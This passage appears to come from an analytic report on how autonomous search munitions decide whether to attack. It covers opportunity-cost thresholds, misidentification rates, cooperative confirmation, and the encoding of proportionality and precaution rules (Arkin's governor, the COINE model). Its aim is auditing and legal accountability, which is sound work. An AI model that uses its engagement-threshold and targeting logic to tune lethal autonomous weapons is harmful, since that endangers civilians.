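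An example with invented numbers shows why. The first target is worth 14.5 and the second 10. Each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying its target, a surviving target fires back half the time, and return fire cannot harm the bomber. The bomber has fired once at the first target, seen no return fire and has two weapons left. The chance that the target is still alive is one third, so another shot has an expected gain of about 2.42. This is less than the opportunity cost of 2.5, but firing again is still better because it may reveal that the target is alive. There is a 1 in 12 chance that the target survives the shot and fires back, and the bomber would then use its last weapon on the first target, where it is worth more than on the second. Including that possibility, the total expected value is 7.60 for firing again and 7.50 for moving on.

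The difference is small, but it shows that a shot can be valuable for the information it provides. An observer would see a second attack on a target that was probably already destroyed. Kalyanam and colleagues think the best policy here probably follows some other threshold, but they have no proof.

*Optimal Sequential Resource Allocation under Error-prone Success Assessment*, an earlier study by Kalyanam, Pachter and Casbeer, showed that the threshold still falls as the stock of munitions grows, even when damage reports are sometimes wrong, if each munition is reliable enough. For example, if reports describe a surviving target as alive 90 per cent of the time and a destroyed one as alive 30 per cent of the time, it is sufficient for each munition to have at least a two-thirds chance of destroying its target.

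Sato's *A Sequential Allocation Problem with Search Cost* models a hunter who has a limited number of bullets and days and pays a fixed cost for each further outing. Without that cost, the lowest target value worth shooting at falls or stays the same as the number of bullets grows, but with it, an extra bullet can make the hunter more selective.

Suppose each shot has a 0.5 chance of success, a missed target stays where it is, and finding one last target worth 10 carries a penalty of 4. With one bullet, going on is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the hunter should shoot at anything worth 2 or more. With two bullets, going on is worth 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, so the hunter should pass over anything worth less than 4. For a weapon, the penalty might be the danger of flying on through defended airspace, and a system carrying more munitions could then ignore a truck that a nearly empty one would attack.

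Resupply can also break the pattern, though less generally than Kalyanam and colleagues suggest. They rely on Sato's *A Stochastic Sequential Allocation Problem Where the Resources Can Be Replenished* (1997), which found that the threshold still falls as the stock grows if it is always best to resupply, if it is never best, or if only one bullet can arrive per period. The exceptions appear when bullets arrive in larger lots, probably because firing one more bullet can bring the stock down to the level where buying a new lot is worthwhile, which reduces the loss from using that bullet. This matters little for a munition on a single flight, but more for a vehicle that returns to a depot.

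Such patterns are hard to predict by intuition. In a related problem, a bomber chooses how many weapons to fire at each attacking aircraft. Counterexamples showed that a bomber with more weapons should sometimes fire fewer of them at the same aircraft, contrary to what researchers had believed for 43 years. An auditor who finds a system becoming more selective as its stock grows should therefore check for a penalty for searching or a resupply rule before concluding that the software is faulty.

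### Limits, prices and shortcuts

The wider theory concerns shoot-look-shoot, the practice of checking the result of one shot before deciding on the next. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004), a review of the field, illustrates its value with a weapon that has a 0.9 chance of destroying a target. Firing two at once gives a 0.99 chance and uses two weapons. Firing one, looking, and firing again only if necessary gives the same chance and uses 1.1 weapons on average.

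However, checking whether a shot has destroyed its target takes time. In missile defence, the defender may have time for only a few rounds of fire at the missiles approaching a base. The best plan is to hold interceptors back in the early rounds, to avoid wasting them on missiles already destroyed, and to fire all that remain in the last round. Running out of time can therefore increase the number of munitions used on one target, as well as lower the threshold for attacking it.

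Opportunity cost also affects which munition a system should choose. Glazebrook and Washburn describe two targets worth 1 each and two different shots, here called A and B. Shot A is certain to destroy target 1 and has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 2. Shot B has a 0.9 chance of destroying target 1 and cannot destroy target 2. A shooter who takes the best immediate result fires A at target 1 and scores only 1, because B is then useless. The best plan is to fire B at target 1 first and keep A in reserve, for an expected score of 1.81. An observer might see the choice of a less reliable munition as an error when a certain one was available.

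The review distinguishes munitions that are limited in number from munitions that are unlimited but have a price per use. A limit makes decisions about different targets depend on each other, because a munition used on one target is unavailable for another, whereas a price lets the system decide about each target separately. When there are very many targets, a well-chosen price can replace a limit, and the system will use about the right number of munitions on average. This price is an opportunity cost that stays fixed for the whole mission.

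Exact solutions are practical for small problems, and methods that assign a value to each scarce resource work well for very large ones, but Glazebrook and Washburn found that medium-sized ones remained difficult. Pytlak and colleagues attribute the difficulty in dynamic weapon-target assignment to the need for instructions covering every combination of surviving and destroyed targets. Each extra target doubles the number of combinations, so twenty targets give more than a million. Researchers are therefore looking for approximate policies with performance guarantees, as in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026). A system that uses an approximation may depart from the ideal threshold in ways that neither the priority list nor the stock of munitions explains.

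### Elapsed time in Gillen's simulations

Gillen's rule for when a search munition should join another's attack is a rough approximation of this kind. Its threshold stays at 1, but elapsed time adds to the score, so the other factors need to contribute less as the search goes on. With a time weight of 0.77, which worked best for clustered targets and a weak warhead, they must contribute 1 at the start and only 0.23 at the end.

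Gillen's formula lowers the threshold at a steady rate. In the radar and truck example with one munition, by contrast, the threshold falls gradually from 7.54 to 5.2 and then drops to zero at the last encounter. Gillen's formula also doesn't include an estimate of how many targets the munitions have yet to find, so it would lower the threshold just as fast over an area full of undiscovered radars as over an empty one.

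Elapsed time had the largest weight in both scenarios with a weak warhead. When Gillen kept the targets clustered but made the warhead stronger, raising the chance that a hit would destroy its target from 0.5 to 0.8, the best weight on priority rose from 0.14 to 0.36, and the weights on time, priority and direction of flight became more even. Developers who retuned the rule in this way for a new warhead would also change how much the commander's priorities counted.

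Each set of weights improved overall performance in its own scenario by 5 to 7.5 per cent over munitions that did not cooperate, but this gain mostly disappeared in the other scenarios. Gillen looked for a pattern linking the best weights to a scenario's features and found little, apart from some value in waiting until late in the search. The four scenarios also had the same number of targets and munitions, so the weights might transfer even less well to a real battlefield.

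Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, continued this work using a weight that directly balanced the value of further search against that of attacking a known target. The first simulations did not produce the expected behaviour, and Dunkel attributed this to a poor choice of which results to optimise. After changes to the experiments, munitions that cooperated only on attacks still generally destroyed fewer targets than munitions that did not cooperate at all. How readily a munition stops searching to attack may therefore reflect a measure of success that its developers chose badly.

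### One priority list, two missions

An observer who knows the priority list but not the threshold can easily mistake a consistent rule for an erratic one. In the following two missions, the system from the radar and truck example starts with two munitions and has five encounters. The missions differ only in the second target.

| Encounters remaining | First mission | Threshold and result | Second mission | Threshold and result |
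|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Truck | 5.08, holds | Truck | 5.08, holds |
| 3 | Radar | 4.62, engages | Truck | 4.62, holds |
| 2 | Truck | 6.16, holds | Truck | 4.24, holds |
| 1 | Truck | 5.20, holds | Truck | 0, engages |
| 0 | Truck | 0, engages | Truck | 0, engages |

In the first mission, the system passes over three trucks and then attacks a fourth that is identical to them. An observer might suspect that someone had changed the orders during the flight, or that the first three trucks had civilians nearby. Comparing the missions would add to the confusion, because the system attacks the fourth target in one and spares it in the other. The decisions differ because in one mission the system had destroyed a radar two encounters earlier, perhaps many kilometres away.

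The priorities and the rule were the same throughout. To confirm this, an investigator would need the engagement record to show the munitions left at each decision, the number of encounters still forecast, and the estimated chance of finding a radar. That chance may change in flight if the software updates its forecast from what its sensors have detected. Two systems with the same priority list and the same number of munitions could then make different decisions about the same truck because one had flown over ground with fewer targets.

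A commander who wants more predictable behaviour could ask for a fixed threshold for using a munition. With a threshold of 5, the system would attack radars and never trucks. With a threshold of 3, it would attack the first two targets it met, whatever they were. Both rules are easy to explain before launch and check afterwards. In this example, however, their expected military value over five encounters is about 9.4 and 10.4 respectively, roughly a quarter to a third less than the 13.6 for the moving threshold.

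## How search and misidentification affect what is attacked

The radar and truck example assumed that the system identifies objects correctly. In practice, the software sometimes labels a bus as a military truck, and sometimes misses a real target. A search munition is a flying weapon with a built-in warhead that destroys itself when it attacks. If it mistakenly attacks a bus, the passengers may die, and the munition can no longer attack its intended target.

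### The confusion matrix and the false target attack rate

Analysts describe recognition errors with a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the software is to give each label to each kind of object. The simplest has two kinds of object and two labels. The numbers here are invented.

| Software's label | Real target | False target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Not a target | 0.2 | 0.9 |

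Each column adds up to 1, because the software must give every object one label or the other. The top row shows that the munition recognises 80 per cent of the real targets it encounters and attacks 10 per cent of the false ones.

That 10 per cent does not reveal how many wrong attacks to expect, which also depends on how many false targets are in the area. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, combines the two in the false target attack rate:

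α = η × P

Here η is the number of false targets per square kilometre, and P is the chance that the munition attacks a false target it encounters. If both are 0.1, α is 0.01, so a munition that could keep flying after each attack would make one wrong attack per 100 square kilometres on average.

The rate therefore depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. Jacques expects a much lower rate for a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. A commander would learn little from a successful desert trial about how the munition would perform near the junction, even if the software were identical.

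### One real target in 50 square kilometres

Suppose one real target is somewhere in an area A, with every location equally likely, and false targets are spread at random. The munition can reach the real target only if it has not already attacked a false one. The chance of searching an area a without a wrong attack is e^(−αa). Averaging this over every possible location of the target gives the chance of reaching it first:

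(1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

For an area of 50 square kilometres and a rate of 0.01, αA is 0.5 and the chance is about 0.79. At a rate of 0.1, αA is 5 and the chance falls to about 0.20.

The munition must also recognise the target when it gets there. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| False target attack rate | Reaches the real target first | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false target | Makes no attack |
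|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.84 | less than 0.01 |

Moving the munition from open country to a town with ten times as many similar-looking vehicles could change its conditions from those in the second row to those in the third. It would then usually attack the wrong object, even though its software and priority list had not changed.

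A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can make only one wrong attack. A system that carries several munitions can continue after a mistake. If it had enough munitions, at a rate of 0.1 it would make five wrong attacks on average over the same area.

Most reported targets can be false even when recognition is good. Dunkel estimated the chance that a reported target is real by dividing the rate of correct reports by the rate of all reports. With one real target in 50 square kilometres and an 80 per cent chance of recognising it, the rate of correct reports is 0.016 per square kilometre. If the false target attack rate is 0.1 per square kilometre, only 0.016 / 0.116, or about 14 per cent, of reported targets are real. An auditor who finds "80 per cent" in an engagement record should check whether it means the chance of recognising a real target or the chance that this object is one.

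### Attacking or searching on

If all targets have the same value, a munition that reports one does best to attack it at once. A later report would be no more reliable, and there might not be one. Searching on can be better if the reported target has low priority or another munition has already attacked it, because the opportunity cost may then exceed the expected gain. Dunkel's rule compares two scores:

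search score = ξ × chance of a successful search

attack score = (1 − ξ) × β × (1 − p)ⁿ × chance of a successful attack

The weight ξ sets how much the rule favours searching. The value β is 1 for a high-priority target and lower for a low-priority one. An attack destroys its target with probability p, so the probability that the target has survived n earlier attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If β is 0.5 for trucks and p is 0.5, a radar that another munition has attacked once scores the same as an untouched truck, other things being equal. A munition might then attack the truck even though the radar still works and the list ranks radars first.

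Neither score includes a penalty for harming civilians. An attack on a false target counts as a failure and scores zero, as does a search that finds nothing. Dunkel considered false attacks separately only when choosing the weights, because the revised experiments aimed for many destroyed targets and few false attacks.

### Requiring a second look

Dunkel simulated eight munitions under three schemes. In the first, each munition could attack only what it had found itself. In the second, any munition could attack a target that another had reported. The third also required further looks, by the same munition or others, before any attack. The table gives the average results from the revised experiments, in which each attack on a real target had a 0.5 chance of destroying it.

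| False target attack rate | No cooperation | Shared attack | Shared classification and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 destroyed, 0 false attacks | 1.93 destroyed, 0 false attacks | 1.89 destroyed, 0 false attacks |
| 0.005 | 1.79 destroyed, 1.28 false attacks | 1.49 destroyed, 0.88 false attacks | 1.76 destroyed, 0.15 false attacks |
| 0.01 | 1.65 destroyed, 2.35 false attacks | 1.32 destroyed, 1.65 false attacks | 1.85 destroyed, 0.14 false attacks |
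| 0.02 | 1.39 destroyed, 3.72 false attacks | 0 destroyed, 0 false attacks | 1.78 destroyed, 0.41 false attacks |

With no false targets, the further looks took time without any benefit, and munitions working together destroyed about 9 per cent fewer targets than those working alone. At a false-target rate of 0.02, they destroyed 28 per cent more, because fewer of them were used up on false targets. The 9 per cent loss is less certain than the 28 per cent gain, because the number of targets destroyed varied by about 0.8 from run to run.

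The zeros under shared attack result from the tuning. As false targets became more common, wrong attacks began to outnumber destroyed targets, so the best weights were those that prevented any attack. An observer would see eight munitions attack nothing they found, with no sign that this came from a calculation made before launch.

Jacques explains why requiring a second munition to confirm a target can either raise or lower the chance of destroying it. If the two munitions' errors are independent, a 0.8 chance of recognising a real target falls to 0.64, while a 0.2 chance of attacking a false target falls proportionally more, to 0.04. In Jacques's simulation of two munitions with a powerful warhead, confirmation lowered the chance of destroying the target from 0.723 to 0.703 when the false target attack rate was 0.005, but raised it from 0.204 to 0.485 when the rate was 0.05.

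Errors by different munitions are rarely independent. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of all non-targets. A munition mistakes them for a target 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time respectively, so the average error rate is 10 per cent. If one munition has already made the mistake, the object is probably of the kind most often mistaken for a target, and the chance that a second munition repeats the mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. Two munitions would therefore wrongly agree 45 per cent more often than if their errors were independent. The problem is worse if both use the same software and approach from the same direction. An auditor should not treat their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

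Later work only partly confirms Dunkel's pattern. Gözaydin (2003), in *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found that cooperation greatly reduced false attacks but also reduced the number of targets destroyed. A 2010 article by Gözaydin with the same title puts the overall reductions at 87.2 per cent for false attacks and 27.7 per cent for targets destroyed. Cooperation did relatively better at the higher of the two simulated false target attack rates, but without the clear reversal that Dunkel found. One possible reason is that Dunkel tuned the weights for each scheme and scenario, whereas Gözaydin used two fixed search weights, the higher of which sharply reduced the number of targets destroyed.

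When munitions cooperated, a larger share of their attacks on real targets also went to high-priority ones. An observer could mistake this for the effect of a stricter priority list.

### The confidence level for an attack

Developers choose the confidence level at which the munition treats an object as a target. A lower level detects more real targets but also accepts more false ones. The next example uses invented values: an area of 50 square kilometres, one real target and 0.1 false targets per square kilometre.

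| Setting | Recognises a real target | Attacks a false target it encounters | Mission ends in an attack on the real target | Mission ends in an attack on a false target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The loose setting recognises the real target most reliably but attacks it least often, because the munition has usually destroyed itself on something else first. Choosing between the strict and middle settings is harder. Someone has to decide whether the middle setting's 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of attacking the real target justifies an 18-point increase in the chance of attacking a false one.

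Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, sets a maximum probability of attacking a false target and then looks for the sensor threshold that makes an attack on the real target most likely. With a maximum of 0.1, only the strict setting in the example would qualify. Rosario also lets the threshold change during the search. Without a maximum, the best threshold would tend to fall towards the end, when there is less search time to lose through a mistaken attack, so the same van could be safe early in the flight and at risk later.

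Gözaydin suggests making each munition quick to report targets and relying on cooperation to remove the false ones. This could work when the munitions make different mistakes, but not when they all consistently misidentify a civilian vehicle.

A priority list can also change how confident the system must be before it attacks, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a radar is worth 10, a truck is worth 4 and the opportunity cost is 2. If the system multiplies each value by the chance that the label is right, and attacks when the result reaches the opportunity cost, it will attack a supposed radar at 20 per cent confidence but a supposed truck only at 50 per cent. Moving a type of target up the list therefore increases the danger to civilian objects that resemble it.

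Subtracting a penalty of 10 for each attack on a false target raises the required confidence to 60 per cent for radars and about 86 per cent for trucks. The system still accepts more doubt about radars, the more valuable target. Requiring a fixed minimum confidence before applying the values would guarantee the same minimum level of certainty for both. A developer who multiplies value by confidence assumes that the legal duty to verify targets permits less certainty about valuable ones, but that is a question for lawyers.

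### Which targets civilian vehicles resemble

Gillen's simulation assumed that software would mistake a non-target for a low-priority target twice as often as for a high-priority one. This is plausible if the high-priority targets are tanks or missile launchers, since a bus looks more like a cargo truck than like a tank.

Under that assumption, the danger to civilian vehicles depends largely on how readily the system attacks low-priority targets. As the radar and truck example showed, the threshold for attacking trucks often drops late in the flight, so civilian trucks could be in most danger then. Removing trucks from the target list might protect civilian trucks more than improving the recognition of radars would.

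The assumption fails when valuable targets look civilian, as with Jacques's command van. If the van is high on the list, its value lowers the confidence needed for an attack, and many ordinary vans look like it. A simulation based on tanks and cargo trucks would not include this combination. Jacques recommends including several types of non-target in the matrix, partly to estimate the harm to civilian vehicles.

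### Recognition errors in field conditions

There is very little public evidence on how often fielded weapons misidentify objects in combat. Recent experiments with other software show how much its performance can drop in conditions that differ from those it was trained in.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in radar images. The software correctly identified which of 40 civilian vehicle types was shown 96.8 per cent of the time in the scenes used for training, but only 22.8 per cent of the time in new scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy in new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of its errors. In a separate test on ten military vehicles, the software was right 73.3 per cent of the time with the vehicle blacked out, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because it had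 learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle.

These figures do not measure how often the wrong target would be attacked, because confusing two models of car would not affect a targeting decision. Shaya's results on gaps in the training images may matter more. When the images covered most vehicle types at the viewing angle used in the test but left out a few, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at that angle. The software assigned most images of the missing types to the types that were covered. If the same happens with a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, adding images of enemy trucks but not of local lorries could make the lorries more likely to be labelled military.

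Results on footage from Ukraine are similarly uneven. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied a general-purpose classifier, without further training, to military vehicles in three public videos. It was right 81 and 88 per cent of the time in two videos and 45 per cent in the third. A commander would most need to know about the third result, and a single average would have hidden it.

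*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage. The best reached an average precision of only about 30 per cent, a score that both missed objects and false detections lower. The study put civilian and military vehicles in one class, so it does not show how well the detectors could tell them apart. None of the three experiments provides a false target attack rate. All three used general or research software, and a military that trained its own on suitable images would probably do better.

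### Errors of identification and errors of weighing

A system makes an identification error when it treats a civilian object as a military one, which raises questions under the rule of distinction and the duty to verify targets. It makes a weighing error when it identifies a military target correctly but underestimates the civilian harm or gives it too little weight, which is a matter of proportionality. Neither error proves a violation by itself, because legality depends on what the people responsible knew and did.

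Misidentification and a low harm penalty also require different remedies. If the software labels a full bus as a troop carrier, it may count the passengers as soldiers and estimate no civilian casualties. Even a harm cap of zero would then allow the attack. Better recognition, a higher confidence threshold or a smaller search area might prevent it. None of these would help if the system correctly identifies an ammunition truck and counts five people beside it, but its harm penalty is too low to stop the attack. Someone would have to raise the penalty or replace it with a cap.

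A developer could handle both errors in one calculation. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a supposed troop carrier is a bus with 30 passengers, an attack that would kill everyone on board has six expected civilian casualties. A cap of five expected casualties would prevent the attack. But if the system instead subtracts a penalty of 1 per expected casualty, and the target has a value of 10, the score is 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2, and the system attacks. Under this scoring, a high enough target value can outweigh doubt about whether the object is a target at all.

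A case from Ukraine shows why investigators should establish the kind of error before proposing a remedy. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its own final target. They think an operator programs these drones to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks out an object it has learned to recognise, like a propane tank. The drone hit a wall while trying to reach a petrol station, and its debris killed the three, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) from the Norwegian news site Tu.no.

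Neither account shows that the software misidentified an object. If it was heading for the kind of tank it had been trained to recognise, more accurate recognition would not have addressed the main legal questions, which are whether the petrol station was a military objective and how much civilian harm the people who chose it expected.

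## Whether the proportionality rule can be computed

Even if a system identifies a target correctly, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the examples so far, a cap or a penalty determined whether the harm was excessive, using a value that someone had chosen and that the treaty does not specify. Researchers and the United States military have developed procedures that compute parts of the proportionality assessment, and each procedure leaves different parts to people.

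### What the rule compares

Harm under Article 51(5)(b) includes injuries and damage to civilian objects, so an estimate of deaths covers only part of it. Many lawyers also count foreseeable later effects, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike on a power station, though they disagree about how far ahead an attacker must look.

In the treaty, "expected" harm means harm that the attacker could foresee, not the statistical average called an expected value. Suppose one attack is certain to kill one civilian, and another has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down a block of flats and killing 100. Both have an expected value of one death, so software that applies a cap or penalty to the average treats them alike. A commander who knew about the flats might reasonably judge the two attacks very differently, and the treaty has no rule for weighing a small chance of a very large loss.

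The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative gains such as a hope that bombing will weaken the enemy's morale. The advantage also changes with events. Destroying a radar matters much more just before friendly aircraft fly past it than an hour later, but a value of 10 stored at launch stays at 10 unless the system is set up to update it. Lawyers also debate how the safety of the attacker's own forces should affect the comparison, and the ICRC held a session on that question at an expert meeting.

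Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. For an autonomous weapon with five munitions, it is unclear whether the attack is the whole mission or each engagement. Suppose four engagements each bring an advantage of 2 and are expected to cause three civilian casualties, and the fifth destroys a headquarters worth 40 without endangering civilians. If the limit were one casualty per unit of advantage, each of the first four engagements would fail, but the mission as a whole would pass, with 12 expected casualties for an advantage of 48.

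The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause "excessive" harm, but the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the attacker knows the harm would be "clearly excessive". A commander can therefore break the rule without committing that crime, and software that blocked only clearly excessive attacks would permit some unlawful ones.

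### The reasonable commander and the missing unit

Lawyers judge the comparison by the standard of the reasonable military commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, in good faith and on the information known at the time. A commander cannot excuse an attack by sincerely believing that enemy civilians count for little. But two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same attack without either breaking the law.

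The proportionality rule has no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so people applying it can disagree. The treaty gives no way to convert the loss of a radar into a number of civilian deaths. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist who has studied experts' proportionality judgements, describes the missing element as a coefficient that would turn military value into a permitted number of casualties. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

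Some comparisons don't need the coefficient. If an attack is proportionate, then so is any attack that offers more military advantage and less civilian harm. An auditor could search a system's records for cases where it refused one attack because of civilian harm but carried out another that offered less advantage and more harm. Those decisions would be inconsistent whatever coefficient the developers had in mind.

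### Choosing the weapon and the objective

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to minimise harm through their choice of means and methods, even when an attack would meet the proportionality limit. If a small warhead would destroy a truck with one expected casualty and a large one would do so with four, the attacker must use the small one where feasible, even if four casualties would not be excessive. Waiting for a street to empty or approaching from another direction can also be a precaution. A system that tests only one option against the proportionality limit therefore does not apply this requirement.

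Article 57(3) applies the same concern to the choice of target. Suppose two bridges carry the same supply route, one in a town and one in open country, and destroying either would stop the supplies. The attacker must choose the one in open country.

A priority list can obscure this duty. If a commander ranks every target in strict order, no two targets tie, so software that applies Article 57(3) only to ties will never apply it. But the treaty requires only a "similar" advantage, which need not be equal. The bridge in the town might rank one place higher because it is slightly closer, or because a planner entered it first. An auditor should check whether the ranking reflects a real difference in military advantage.

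Article 57(3) is harder to apply to a searching weapon, which usually compares a target it has found with targets it may find later. A truck beside a house and a truck on an empty road offer a similar advantage, but the second may never appear. The article refers to a choice that is "possible", and it is debatable whether that includes a choice between a known target and a likely one. Even if it doesn't, waiting to attack the first truck might still be a feasible precaution. It is also disputed whether the provision is customary law. The United States argued in 1991 that it was not, and that attackers could take account of their mission and the risk to their forces.

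### When precise munitions are scarce

An attacker must choose less harmful means only where feasible, which states commonly define as practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare (2009), by a group of experts convened at Harvard University, finds no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but adds that in some situations an attacker cannot meet the duty to minimise civilian harm without them.

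On a permissive reading, a commander may save precise munitions for later targets, because the scarcity of these munitions is one of the circumstances that determine feasibility. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers partly support this reading in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 COINE workshop paper. They write that commanders may choose a more reasonable option if a precaution would sacrifice too much military advantage.

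On a stricter reading, scarcity can affect which weapon is feasible but cannot make excessive harm acceptable. The commander has to assess proportionality for the weapon that will be used. If only an unguided bomb is available and its expected harm is excessive, the commander must postpone or cancel the attack.

Saving a precise munition for a later target can reduce total expected casualties. Suppose a system has one precise munition and one unguided one. Attacking the first target would cause one expected casualty with the precise munition and six with the unguided one. A second target may appear later in a crowded area, where the figures would be two and twenty.

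| Munition used on the first target | Expected casualties, first target | Expected casualties, second target if attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Unguided | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If the system would attack both targets in any case, saving the precise munition for the second adds five casualties now and avoids eighteen later. This reduces expected harm if the second target has more than about a 28 per cent chance of appearing. But if twenty casualties would be excessive for the second target, the system could not lawfully attack it with the unguided munition. Using the precise munition first would then lead to one casualty in total, while saving it would lead to eight and allow the system to destroy the second target. Destroying that target may still be a legitimate military reason for saving the munition, but a commander should not present the choice as a way of protecting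 civilians.

The readings also differ on whether it matters who caused the shortage. If only that morning's stock counts, a commander with no precise munitions may have had no better option. A wider reading also considers the planners who used those munitions on trucks the week before, since Article 57 also binds people who plan attacks. On that reading, an autonomous weapon's loadout and engagement threshold are relevant to the legal inquiry. A threshold that lets the weapon use its precise munitions early may leave it only harmful options later in the flight.

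### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a design in 2009 for an "ethical governor", a software component that checks an autonomous system's proposed attacks before the system carries them out. The governor converts sensor reports and other information into statements such as "the target is a military vehicle", then compares these statements with constraints that people have written from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

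Some constraints are prohibitions, and the governor blocks any attack that would violate one. In one simulated scenario, it blocked an attack on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, because a constraint protected the site. If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether the mission orders oblige the system to attack. If they don't, the system holds fire.

The governor assesses proportionality only after that. It searches the available weapons, ways of aiming them and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target while keeping civilian harm low. The harm must also be acceptable for the target's level of military necessity. If no combination meets these conditions, the governor refuses permission.

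The search is a reasonable way to carry out the duty to choose less harmful means, provided the harm estimates are sound. But people must judge what harm is excessive, because they supply the level of military necessity and the harm that each level permits. Two militaries could get different decisions about the same truck from the same governor if they set these inputs differently. The cemetery scenario is also a poor test of proportionality, since the prohibition stopped the attack before any comparison of harm and advantage.

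### The COINE targeting-cycle model

The model from the COINE workshop goes further and expresses the legal rules as formulas. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers describe a hypothetical system that could perform all the commander's functions, but they do not claim that militaries can build every part of it today.

The commander first sets goals, which the software stores as minimum levels for the components of military advantage. The software lists the possible decisions, each with a target, weapon and timing, and predicts the results of each decision and their probabilities. It scores those results with a function trained on numbers that human annotators gave to possible outcomes for values such as military advantage and civilian life. It then multiplies the scores by the probabilities to calculate each decision's expected military advantage (MA) and expected incidental harm (IH).

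The software then applies five filters. One removes decisions that break weapons treaties, and another removes those that fall short of the commander's goals. The other three cover proportionality, harm minimisation and Article 57(3). The software then ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

The proportionality filter is:

a decision is legal if IH / MA ≤ p

The threshold p is Sulitzeanu-Kenan's missing coefficient. It has the same effect as a harm penalty of 1/p plus an option to hold fire, because both rules reject an attack when its harm divided by p exceeds its value. Kwik and colleagues do not say who should set p. Its meaning depends on how the annotators scored military advantage. If they used a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, p would have to be a tenth as large to give the same decisions.

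The three targets used earlier to compare decision rules show how the filters interact.

| Target | Military advantage | Expected harm | Harm divided by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With p at 0.7, all three pass the proportionality filter, and with p at 0.5 only B and C do.

The minimisation filter passes a decision only if its ratio of casualties to advantage is lower than every other decision's. If the software applies the filter to the whole list, only C passes, which leaves nothing to rank. The filter would also favour a trivial target that endangered nobody over any important target that endangered someone, which the law does not require. It makes more sense to run the filter separately for each target, to compare weapons and timings. Even then, a ratio can favour the more harmful option. An attack with an advantage of 10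 and three casualties has a lower ratio than one with an advantage of 6 and two casualties.

For Article 57(3), the formula compares two decisions, x and y:

if MAx ≈ MAy and IHx < IHy, select x; otherwise select y

Taken literally, the formula fails when the advantages are not similar. If decision x has a military advantage of 10 and endangers nobody, and decision y has an advantage of 2 and endangers eight people, the formula selects y. The paper's description of the filter shows more clearly that it is meant to remove the more harmful of two decisions with the same military advantage.

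The corrected filter still needs a definition of "similar". Suppose values within 1 of each other are similar, and the minimisation filter runs separately for each target. The filter then removes B, because C is nearly as valuable and endangers nobody. It keeps A, because no target of similar value is safer. With p at 0.7 and two munitions, the system attacks A and C, with six expected casualties. It could have attacked B and C, with one, so the filter has increased the expected harm. Article 57(3) did not require the system to discard B, because with two munitions it did not have to choose between B and C.

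Another difficulty is that similarity does not carry over from one pair of targets to the next, so a target that the system doesn't attack can change which one it attacks. Take three targets worth 10, 9 and 8, with six, four and two expected casualties. The second removes the first, and the third removes the second, so the system attacks the target worth 8. The first and third do not count as similar, so without the second, the system would have ranked the target worth 10 first.

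One merit of the model is that readers can find these faults, and developers could repair them. Kwik and colleagues deliberately keep the legal tests explicit, while allowing less transparent methods such as neural networks to produce the estimates. The comparison with p is easy to check, but much of the dispute is about the estimates. The scores for military advantage and civilian life depend on how the annotators valued each outcome and how the software generalised from their answers.

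### Collateral damage estimation and the casualty cut-off

The United States military uses a more modest procedure for planned strikes, called collateral damage estimation. A 2009 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes it as a sequence of checks that become more detailed as the danger to civilians rises. Staff confirm the target's identity, look for civilians and protected objects within range of the weapon's effects, and consider whether another weapon or method would reduce the harm. If civilians are still at risk, staff estimate casualties from the types of buildings nearby and how many people usually occupy them at that time of day.

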